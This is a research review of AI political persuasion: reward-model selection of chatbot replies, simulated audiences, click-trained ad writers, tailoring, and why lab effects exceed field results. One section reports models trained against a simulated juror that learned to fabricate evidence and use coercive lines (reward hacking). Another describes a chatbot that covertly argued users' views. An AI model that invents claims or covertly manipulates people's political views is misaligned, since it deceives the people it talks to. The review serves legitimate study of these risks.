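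The ideal data for training a model to predict candidate choice would show which ads changed which people's votes. Nobody has such a record, because the ballot is secret. A vendor can instead train on clicks, donations or turnout, or on survey experiments like those in the Swayable archive, which measure what people say.

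## Experiments that showed optimized or tailored messages to real people

A year before the petition experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a simulator on what people said after hearing an argument, then used it to choose what a chatbot told the next person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports their three survey experiments, which involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group had no such conversation.

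### Picking the best of 12 replies

Hackenburg and colleagues built the simulator by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to predict, from any point in a conversation, how persuasive that conversation would turn out to be. The result was both a grounded simulator and what AI researchers call a reward model, which is a model that scores another model's output.

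In the second experiment, the chatbot drafted 12 replies at each turn, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. In the third, the reward model chose from 20. Other participants talked to the same chatbots without this selection.

Choosing among drafts added 2.32 percentage points to the persuasive effect of two open-source Llama models. The smaller one, with eight billion parameters, went from moving people about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models, which already moved people around 10 points, gained only 0.63. They gained nothing in the second experiment and 0.80 points in the third. The difference in the number of drafts can't explain much of that gap, since the best of 20 should beat the average by only about 15% more than the best of 12 would.

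Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models gained less because their replies are more consistent, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. If so, small differences between the replies' effects limited the gain, and a campaign that asks a current chatbot for 100 drafts could have the same problem. The researchers also think a reward model could do better than theirs, which chose only among replies that followed the same persuasion strategy. Replies with different strategies would have varied more.

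In other respects the test favored the simulator. The training data came from the same survey platform as the test, covered the same kinds of issues and used the same rating scale. A campaign doesn't have 56,000 recorded conversations with voters, although a large vendor or an AI company might.

### Other ways to make a chatbot more persuasive

The experiments also measured several alternatives to choosing among replies:

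| Change | Compared with | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies, open-source models | Same models, no picking | 2.32 |
| Reward model picks replies, commercial models | Same models, no picking | 0.63 |
| Training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations | Same models, untrained | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | Instruction to be as persuasive as possible | 2.29 |
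| Ten times the computing power in training | Trend across models | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The rows cover different models, so a sender can't simply add their gains together. A short instruction to argue with facts gained more than three times as much as the reward model did on commercial models, and it is free to use. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o gained even more, though as far as anyone outside the company knows, they weren't meant to make it more persuasive.

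Hackenburg and colleagues found that the instruction about facts works best by testing eight strategies on people. Moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views, both have good support in the research literature, but they did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. A sender who picked a strategy from that literature could easily have picked badly. Nobody reports whether a simulated public would have ranked the eight correctly.

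To estimate the combined effect of all the improvements, the researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations whose settings were predicted to be the most persuasive. These moved people 15.9 points, 69% more than the average conversation's 9.4. But that average includes weak models and poor strategies, and the gain is only about 35% over the 11.8 points that the best commercial model achieved without a reward model.

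*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result about training. Its 835 US participants read texts on ten political questions. The researchers had first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites, because it would otherwise refuse requests to persuade. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed a reader's rating more than the other. Training on arguments raised persuasion by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy stage, while training on the pairs added only 0.03.

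However, a model that has just learned to imitate conspiracy websites is a poor starting point, so the second stage may mostly have repaired its writing. With about 170 people per group, the margin of error on the 0.03 estimate is roughly 0.2 either way, so a useful gain is still possible. The study is weak evidence against optimizing on human preferences, and somewhat better evidence that the gain depends on how good the writer already is.

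### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims that the chatbots made. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but most of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

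Among the Llama models, using the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.2 percentage points. Telling a chatbot to use facts reduced accuracy much more. With that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. In the 500 conversations with the most persuasive settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

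The false claims may not have contributed to the persuasion. Telling the larger Llama model to invent information made it no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, persuasion rose with the number of claims, and the number of false ones made no detectable difference after controlling for the total. A chatbot that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may make false claims because it runs out of accurate ones.

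The number of claims explains less of the reward model's effect. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. For the Llama models, the reward model's choices added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. The rest presumably came from something else in the replies.

### Messages that a simulated audience picked

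Unlike the reward model, which needed tens of thousands of people to train it, a simulated public in the usual sense needs none. *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Large Language Models* (Liu, Yen and colleagues, 2025) tested a simulated public by showing people the messages it chose. The method, called Explore-Generate-Simulate, used GPT-4 throughout.

They wrote eight scenarios, such as an airline addressing the press after a crash. For each one, GPT-4 first produced four pieces of advice, including one meant to be unorthodox. It then wrote 30 messages, each based on one or two pieces of advice. Finally, it listed the audiences that mattered, gave each a weight, and compared every pair of messages from each audience's point of view. The message with the best weighted record across these comparisons won.

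The researchers then had 652 UK participants rate the messages from 0 to 10 for how well they would achieve the speaker's goal. The simulator's picks averaged 6.42. A message GPT-4 wrote without any of these steps averaged 5.60, and one it wrote after reasoning about the scenario averaged 5.88.

Those comparisons combine the benefit of the advice with the benefit of choosing. Liu, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper, separates them by comparing each pick with the average of all 30 messages:

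| Scenario | Average message | Simulator's pick |
|---|---|---|
| Airline after a plane crash | 6.03 | 7.95 |
| Phone launch | 6.03 | 7.05 |
| Haggling with an artisan | 5.95 | 5.85 |
| Barista hoping for a tip | 4.08 | 5.40 |
| Sharing secrets with a coworker | 5.36 | 5.55 |
| Dating profile | 5.41 | 5.05 |
| White lie on a date | 6.75 | 6.70 |
| Confronting a husband | 6.18 | 7.80 |

Choosing among messages added 0.7 points on average, while the advice did little for the typical message. The chosen messages were about 0.86 standard deviations better than the average message. Always choosing the best of 30 would gain about two standard deviations, so the implied ranking accuracy is roughly 0.4. That is close to GPT-4's uncorrected 0.47 in survey megastudies, but eight scenarios with 20 ratings per message are too little data for a precise estimate.

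In the haggling scenario, the unorthodox advice was to offer the artisan promotion on social media in return for a discount. GPT-4's simulated audience ranked a message based on this idea first, but people rated messages that used it 5.56 on average, compared with 6.20 for the others. The researchers knew to remove the idea only because they had these human ratings. When they ran the method again without it, the new winner scored 6.60.

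*Leveraging Large Language Models for Personalized Public Messaging* (Das, Bearfield and Mueller, 2025) compared simulated and real choices more directly. It combined 17 versions of the main text, three comparisons with other counties and three endings into 153 messages about COVID-19 rules. GPT models playing five types of people, from fierce opponents of the rules to full supporters, picked the more persuasive message from each pair they were shown. Then 2,040 real people each chose the type that best described them and did the same task.

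The models' results closely matched people's on which components mattered. The version with the most statistics did best with both, and a success story did better than a failure story. But the main texts differed mostly in how much detail they gave, so a model could match people well just by favoring more detail. Simulating one type cost about $15, compared with $1,200 for 400 people on the survey platform Prolific.

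A bigger problem with asking which message is more persuasive is that people may not know. In the study of advocacy messages by Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, laypeople were barely better than chance at predicting what would persuade others, so a simulator that agrees with people's guesses may be reproducing their mistakes.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Das and colleagues measured whether anyone changed their mind, even in a survey. A direct test would show some voters the ad chosen using a simulated public and others an ad chosen at random from the same pool, then compare their opinions some weeks later. This would require an enormous sample unless the first ad were much better than the random one, as the arithmetic for field experiments shows.

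### Facebook ads trained on clicks

In commerce, outcomes are easier to measure and experiments can include far more people. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on a Meta tool that rewrites advertisers' text. The researchers all worked at Meta, which sells the ads.

The researchers first trained a reward model on old Facebook ads. Many advertisers had run several texts with the same picture, title and targeting, so the researchers could pair these texts and label the one with the higher click rate as better. They also tried training the model to predict click rates directly, but the model trained this way was worse at ranking similar texts.

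They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn higher scores. For an original ad x and a rewritten version y, the training maximized the average of

r(x, y) − β·KL − α·length(y),

where r is the reward model's score and KL measures how far the writing model has drifted from where it started. The weights β and α set the penalties for drifting and for writing long ads. The result was a model called AdLlama.

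For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a version of the same small Llama model trained only to imitate good examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate. The p-value of 0.03 implies a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 13%. These gains are relative, so if the click rate were otherwise 1%, a 6.7% gain would add about seven clicks per 10,000 views.

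This is good evidence that optimizing text against a grounded simulator can change behavior in ordinary life. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations. Meta's system tests ads on real users and favors the variations that perform best, so some of the gain may come from giving it more to choose from.

AdLlama beat an imitation model built on Llama 2, which was already old by the time of the experiment, so the result doesn't show how much AdLlama would help an advertiser with a good copywriter or a current chatbot. Jiang and colleagues chose clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. For a campaign that wants votes, a click is even further from the goal than it is for an advertiser that wants purchases.

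### Tailoring messages to the reader

Optimization can also mean giving each person a different message. Campaigners call this microtargeting when they base the message on data about the recipient. Tailoring should help only if people differ in which messages persuade them.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested tailoring in three ways. They gave the chatbot the person's initial opinion and reasons, trained chatbots on conversations that included this information, and added it to the input of the reward model used to select replies. The second and third methods also used facts such as age, education and party. Tailoring increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and never by more than one point, compared with the same methods without personal information.

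These experiments might understate how much tailoring helps a one-way message, because even a chatbot that starts out knowing nothing about someone learns what they think as the conversation goes on. But Argyle and colleagues also found little benefit from tailoring in their 2025 study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. According to a summary in *LLM-Generated Ads* by Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), AI-written content changed attitudes, but personalized content was only modestly more effective than a well-written generic message.

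Earlier results were more favorable. In 2023, Tappin and colleagues used tests on real people to predict which message would work best on whom. In one survey experiment, their targeting beat the alternatives by 70% or more on average, but most of the advantage appeared on only one of two issues, and targeting people by more than one trait didn't help. In 2024, Matz and colleagues reported four studies with 1,788 participants on subjects such as exercise and charitable giving. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, messages that ChatGPT matched to people's profiles were more influential than unmatched messages.

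These findings may be compatible. Tappin and colleagues used results from tests on people to choose among existing messages, while most AI studies ask a model to write a message suited to a given person. A message that a model writes for a young woman may sound right for her without being more persuasive to her, and simulators are weak at predicting how groups differ in what persuades them. These differences may also be small, as Coppock and colleagues found for political ads.

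Some often-cited results don't isolate the effect of tailoring. In a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of persuasion by 81% compared with human debaters who had none. That figure combines the effect of the information with the effect of using GPT-4. In a study by Meguellati and colleagues, 400 people compared AI-written and human-written ads, both tailored to personality, and chose the AI ads 51.1% of the time. This shows that a model can tailor ads about as well as a professional, but not whether tailored ads persuade better than untailored ones.

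*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested tailored ads on Meta's platforms in the UK rather than in a survey. Three language models wrote 780 ads for newspaper articles, and GPT-4o scored each ad for persuasiveness, relevance to the audience and faithfulness to the article. The researchers then ran top-scoring ads for one article. They ran none of the rejected ads, so the study can't show what selecting ads this way added.

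The experiment compared ways of tailoring messages to women, men, young adults and older adults. Each person saw one of five versions: a picture with no text, a general text, or a text tailored in tone, in theme or in the details it drew from the article. None of the tailored versions reliably raised engagement, such as likes, comments and shares, and tailoring the tone reduced it among older adults. Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people per group, so differences of up to about five points could be due to chance.

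The comparison wasn't fully randomized either. Meta's testing tool splits the audience, but within each part its system still shows the ad to the people it predicts will respond. The ad's wording can affect who sees it. In a separate test without targeting, men made up 63% of the people who saw the picture alone, but 54% of those who saw it with text addressing women. Text written for older adults instead reduced their share from 14% to 8%.

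El Fraihi and colleagues also asked 800 people from the same groups which text they found most appealing. Women, men and young adults most often chose the general text. In the live test, that text had the lowest engagement of the five among women (21%, compared with 25% to 27%) and among young adults. Most of these gaps could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people's stated preferences predicted what they did. A simulated audience that reproduced those preferences perfectly would have picked the general text for all three groups.

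### Learning the simulator's quirks

A sender can use a simulator to choose among finished messages or to train the model that writes them. Training is riskier because it puts no limit on how far the sender can exploit the simulator's errors.

Suppose the true effects of 100 ads have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the simulator adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its ranking accuracy is then 0.6. The ad that scores highest in simulation should score about 1.25 points above average there and be about 0.45 points better than average in reality. The sender still gains by choosing it, though the simulated advantage is almost three times the real one.

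Each round of training makes the writing model produce more of whatever scores well, rather than choose from a fixed set of ads, so it can end up writing messages quite unlike any used to check the simulator. The simulator's errors on such messages may be large and systematic, so the simulated score can keep rising while the real effect stops growing or falls. AI researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking. Meta's penalty for drifting from the original model is a standard precaution against it.

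In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues studied what a persuader learns in this way. They turned 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey court into a game. A small language model played the prosecutor and argued for conviction in three rounds, using a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and reported after each round how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in that probability.

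After 100 training steps against a "stubborn" juror, who began at 10%, the prosecutors raised the probability by an average of 86 points, to about 96%, in cases they had not seen. Before training, the two models had raised it by 49 and 37 points.

They also invented more evidence, with fabricated claims rising from about one per game to more than six. The increase carried over to games they hadn't been trained on, in which they played a house seller or a nutritionist. Nobody had told the models to lie, but a false claim earned the same reward as a true one if it moved the juror equally far.

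The trained prosecutors also used more lines such as "I urge you to update your belief," which Wei and colleagues classify as coercion. Such lines also look like a quirk of the simulation, since the juror's task was to report an updated belief. A real juror would probably find them odd.

Some of the fabrication was apparently not deliberate. When the researchers asked the prosecutor models whether their invented claims were true, the models became worse at recognizing the inventions as training went on. They also made more mistakes when asked during the game than outside it. A safeguard that relies on a model to recognize its own fabrications would miss these cases.

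Training the prosecutors to recognize fabrications made them almost perfect at it, but they went on using about as many forbidden tactics as before. Listing those tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the benefit faded as training continued. Deducting points for each tactic that a monitoring model detected cut their use by more than half. Prosecutors trained with these deductions still became about a quarter better at moving the juror, but those trained without them improved far more. The best compromise combined the deductions with honest examples from a stronger model.

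No people took part, so the experiment can't show whether the trained prosecutors would persuade anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling their model to invent information made it no more persuasive, which gives some reason to doubt that they would. If people respond in that way, a sender who trains against a simulated public could end up with less honest messages that are no more effective.

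The same comparison suggests that the method strongly affects accuracy. Choosing among 12 replies with a reward model trained on people lowered accuracy by about two points, while training against a simulated juror, without penalties, multiplied fabrications several times over. The models and tasks differ too much to say how much of that gap comes from the training and how much from replacing people with a simulation. A sender can avoid both problems by choosing among drafts and checking the winner on real people.

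## Laboratory studies of conversational AI, and why their effects exceed field results

Much of the alarm about AI persuasion comes from experiments in which people chat with a language model that argues for one side. These conversations move opinions by 2 to more than 20 percentage points, while the average late campaign contact in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments moved candidate choice by 0.13 points. But the chatbot experiments measure how much a persuasive model can change the opinion of someone who gives it several minutes of attention, and most of them did not use an audience, simulated or real, to choose the chatbot's replies.

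### Chatbots in three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run before the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025).

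A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris in about six minutes. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a summary from the US think tank AEI, puts this at roughly four times the average effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020.

The effect on how people said they would vote was smaller. Pro-Harris conversations raised the share who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 points, and pro-Trump conversations raised Trump's share by 1.4. These are changes from before to after the conversation. Comparing people who talked to one chatbot with those who talked to the other gives larger figures, 3.1 and 2.2 points, because it combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides.

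Lin and colleagues found larger effects in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved candidate ratings by about ten points, and in Massachusetts, where they moved opinions on legalizing psychedelics by 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Support for Canada's Conservative candidate, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 points when the chatbot argued for him in an ordinary conversation, but by only 2.5 when it had to avoid facts and evidence.

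Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later and report that about a third of the effect remained. They calculated this from how well each person's change during the conversation predicted their change at the follow-up. This method has more statistical power than comparing the groups, but it can find persistence where there is none. People answer a 0-to-100 question a little differently each time, even when their opinion hasn't changed. The rating after the conversation is therefore partly a second measurement of the original opinion, and would help predict the follow-up rating even if the chatbot's influence had vanished. The simulations that the researchers ran to support the method leave out this random variation.

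In a direct comparison of the two groups at follow-up, the effect on candidate preference is 26% of its original size and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Other experiments provide better evidence that some of the effect lasts.

### Against ads, debaters and canvassers

Chatbots' persuasive effects in surveys are alarming only if they exceed those of ordinary campaign material. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared the effects in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In the larger experiment, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Others discussed the question with one of four leading chatbots available in August 2025.

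The video ad raised support by 13.5 points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. The ad raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 5.9 points and the chatbots raised it by 13.6. The 5.9 figure comes from an earlier experiment, because a technical fault had replaced the minimum-wage ad with a blank page. The researchers adjusted it for differences between the samples.

The chatbots clearly moved opinion more than the ad did, though they also had more time. A typical participant read 614 words from the chatbot and typed 68, which takes several times as long as watching the ad. The ad's result is more informative about the gap between laboratory and field. The short video moved opinion by 13.5 points in this survey, while the average 2020 presidential ad in the Swayable archive moved vote choice by less than one. Most of the difference between a 20-point effect and a real campaign's 0.13 is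 therefore not due to AI.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people. In the experiments on attitudes, 4,055 people chatted by text with a partner about one of ten UK policies, for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether the partner was human. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

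| Persuader | Effect on attitudes (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 3.3 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.4 to 8.5 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.8 to 8.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 6.8 to 9.7 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 7.7 to 11.8 |

AI moved people by about 13 to 14 points. As coaching, 43 of the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but didn't close it.

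Hackenburg and colleagues eliminated the AI's persuasive advantage over coached debaters by limiting it to human length and speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. A campaign that sends ads or short texts can't use the AI's full advantage, because people are unlikely to read 37 claims in an ad.

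The AI also did better at raising money. In a separate experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, or having a neutral chat. Compared with the neutral-chat group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The experiment measured actual donations, but the stakes were low and the money had just come from the researchers. The canvassers also had to type to strangers, which may not be what they do best.

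*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) seems to contradict these results. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations, p = 0.53), which doesn't mean that the AI failed to persuade. The search ended in May 2025, so the analysis included no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 40% of the participants were in studies of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and almost half came from one earlier study by Chen, Kalla and others. In seven of the 12 comparisons, the model wrote a single message instead of holding a conversation. The meta-analysis is good evidence that older models only matched people, but it provides little evidence about current ones.

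### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

To test persuasion among people using a chatbot for their own everyday purposes, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

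Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Random assignment made the groups alike, and the researchers used the same measures for both, so differences in the sample or the wording can't explain the result. Stubbornness can't explain it either, because similar people changed their minds in the open conversation.

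Secrecy is an unlikely explanation too. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing that a chatbot intends to persuade makes it less persuasive, so hiding the intention should have increased the effect. The more likely reason is that people seldom bring up economic policy with a chatbot, and that a few slanted sentences in an answer persuade less than a conversation devoted to the subject. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

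The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations between two of them, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier answers. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

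### Why the effects shrink outside the laboratory

Participants in a survey experiment have agreed to take part, are paid and have a reason to keep reading. Hackenburg and colleagues also excluded people who failed an engagement check. Voters can close the chat window or never open it, and they may resent being approached. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaign contacting them through a person or a chatbot, and reports that people penalize both attempts to persuade and the use of AI.

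It is hard to say how much of the gap between laboratory and field results attention alone accounts for. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive if it ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%. These are guesses, and people in this field are poor at guessing which messages work.

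Timing accounts for another large part, because most experiments measure opinions within minutes of the conversation. Several teams have gone back to their participants later:

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, US candidate preference | Over a month | 26% to 34%, depending on the method |
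| Chen and colleagues (2025), support for in-state tuition | Five weeks | About 38% |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), average of three immigration questions | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), UK policies | 5 to 10 months | About 14% |

In the last of these, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when people received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

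A shift of 1.9 points after most of a year is still impressive for one conversation. It is also evidence that people had not simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear, because an effect of politeness would probably have faded by then. But if a sender talks to voters in January, only a fraction of the effect remains in November.

Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that real voters also hear from the other side. In the experiments, one side makes its case unopposed for several minutes. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the chatbots moved vote intentions by 2.1 points in one direction and 1.4 in the other. If both campaigns had equally good chatbots and reached the same people, much of the effect could cancel out.

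The size of the effect also depends on the issue. Lin and colleagues used similar chatbots but got average effects of 2 to 3 points in a race between two of the best-known people in America, and 10 to 14 points on a state ballot measure about psychedelics. Voters who have heard most of the arguments have less to learn from a chatbot. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since Canadians and Poles also knew their candidates and the effects there were larger. But Kalla and Broockman found a similar pattern with ordinary campaigning, which worked better on ballot measures than in general elections.

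Researchers also tend to pick issues on which people can change their minds. The debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study chose the policies they expected to argue most persuasively. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* took most of its 60 issues from those on which earlier research had found the most persuasion. That is sensible for a study of disclosure, but the study's average effect would be a poor guide to persuasion on political issues in general.

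Attention can't explain the whole gap, though. In the fall of 2016, the canvassers in Kalla and Broockman's experiments had no detectable effect even on people who came to the door and talked.

Finally, the size of an effect depends on how opinion is measured. A person who moves from 45 to 55 on a 100-point scale counts as a ten-point change on that scale but as a full convert on a yes-or-no measure. The 21-point figure from Velez and colleagues comes from a yes-or-no measure. If opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations could move at most about 14% of people across any dividing line, so many participants were probably close to it already. In standard deviations, the open conversation was about 11 times as effective as the covert chatbot, rather than 21 times.

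For these reasons, it would be wrong to shrink an effect from one study by a fixed percentage. Some of the differences reduce how many people get the message, others reduce how long it works, and the choice of scale only changes how large the result looks.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI persuasion worked as well in the world as it does in studies, we should be able to see it by now, and finds no evidence of it. The lack of evidence counts against effects of ten points, but not against small ones. An effect of half a point would be almost impossible to see in election results, even if campaigns were using AI persuasion everywhere.

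### What a conversation costs

The 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues offers a way to put exposure and persuasion together. It builds on the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. A laboratory study measures acceptance among people who have already received the message, so a sender also needs to know how many people will receive it and what that costs. In simple form:

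average effect on everyone approached = share who have the conversation × effect on those who have it

cost per person persuaded = cost per conversation ÷ effect on those who have it

To find the missing numbers, Chen and colleagues bought ads on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. The ads reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 (0.88%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

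In the survey experiment, a conversation raised support for in-state tuition by about 13 points immediately and 5 points after five weeks. Averaged across everyone who saw the ad, the five-week effect would be 0.88% × 5 points, or 0.044 points, which is about one person persuaded for every 2,300 who saw it.

The ads, gift cards and computing cost about $269, or $3.69 for each of the 73 conversations. At 0.05 people persuaded per conversation, that is $74 per person persuaded. Chen and colleagues report $53 because they also count 29 people who wrote only one message. They estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per person persuaded, depending on how a campaign finds people to talk to, compared with $100 for YouTube video ads.

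The cost comparison between chatbots and video ads depends almost entirely on how much of its survey effect an ad is assumed to keep on YouTube. Chen and colleagues got $100 per person persuaded by assuming 1%, the lowest answer any of their experts gave. With the median answer of 14%, the ad would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than a chatbot. They also assumed that the chatbot keeps all of its survey effect, which is generous, since they noticed that people who came from Meta ads engaged less with it than paid survey participants did.

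Reach is the tighter limit. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the Meta ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Recruiting every American on Prolific would produce only about 5,500 votes.

These "votes" are people who changed their minds about college tuition. For a presidential race, suppose a conversation moves vote intentions by 2.1 points, as Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris chatbot did, and a third of that effect lasts. The Meta campaign would then win about one vote for every 16,000 people who saw the ad, at over $500 per vote.

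### What conversation adds and what selection adds

None of these figures measures how much a sender gains by testing messages on a simulated public. Lin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Hackenburg and colleagues (in the experiment against the debaters) gave a model instructions and compared it with an ad, a person or a chatbot arguing the other side. They did not compare replies that had scored well in simulation with replies that had not.

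The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues allow a rough breakdown of the effect. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the gain was 3.6 points (52%), so the fixed messages from both models must have moved people by about 7 points. Having a reward model choose the replies added another 0.63 points for commercial models. The largest part of the effect therefore came from showing a competent argument to someone who had to read it, a smaller part from the exchange, and a very small part from selecting replies.

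The benefit of conversation is also uncertain. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos.

Facts seem to matter more than the back-and-forth. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment on conspiracy theories in which a chatbot barred from using facts reduced belief by only 3.8 points, while one that supplied facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade reduced it by 11.6. Halving the length of the chatbot's replies did not detectably weaken the effect, but even the short versions contained about 18 claims, more than the slowed-down AI made against the debaters. This suggests that a sender limited to short messages has to find the few facts that work,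 and choosing among drafts might help.

Some selection did go into the strongest results. Against the debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues used strategies that had done well in their earlier tests on people. But they chose from only a handful of strategies, tested on thousands of real participants, and even that choice may not carry over to other models. When Chen, Kalla and Le gave chatbots the same instruction to argue with facts, it made no difference overall and reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. If a strategy's success depends on which model uses it, a simulator would also have to predict how well the strategy works for each model.

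### Assistants that people already use

All the costs above assume that the sender has to buy attention, but a company with a popular AI assistant already has it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) calls chatbots an increasingly important source of political information. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that someone who gained control of such assistants could quickly run a mass persuasion campaign. In the framework's terms, the cost of reaching people would fall to almost nothing, and the share reached could be far above 0.88%.

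This is the best reply to the argument from exposure, and the covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment is the closest test of it. The chatbot's effect of one point in eight weeks is much smaller than 21 points, but it is an average over everyone who had the chatbot, including any who never mentioned the policy. Taken at face value, it is about eight times Kalla and Broockman's estimate for a late campaign contact. But shifting someone's view of an economic policy is probably easier than changing their vote, and the one-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

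An assistant that leans only slightly to one side would probably persuade people less than one told to argue for a position. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that chatbots told to argue persuaded people, while chatbots that simply gave information had no detectable effect. The estimate for the informational chatbots was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

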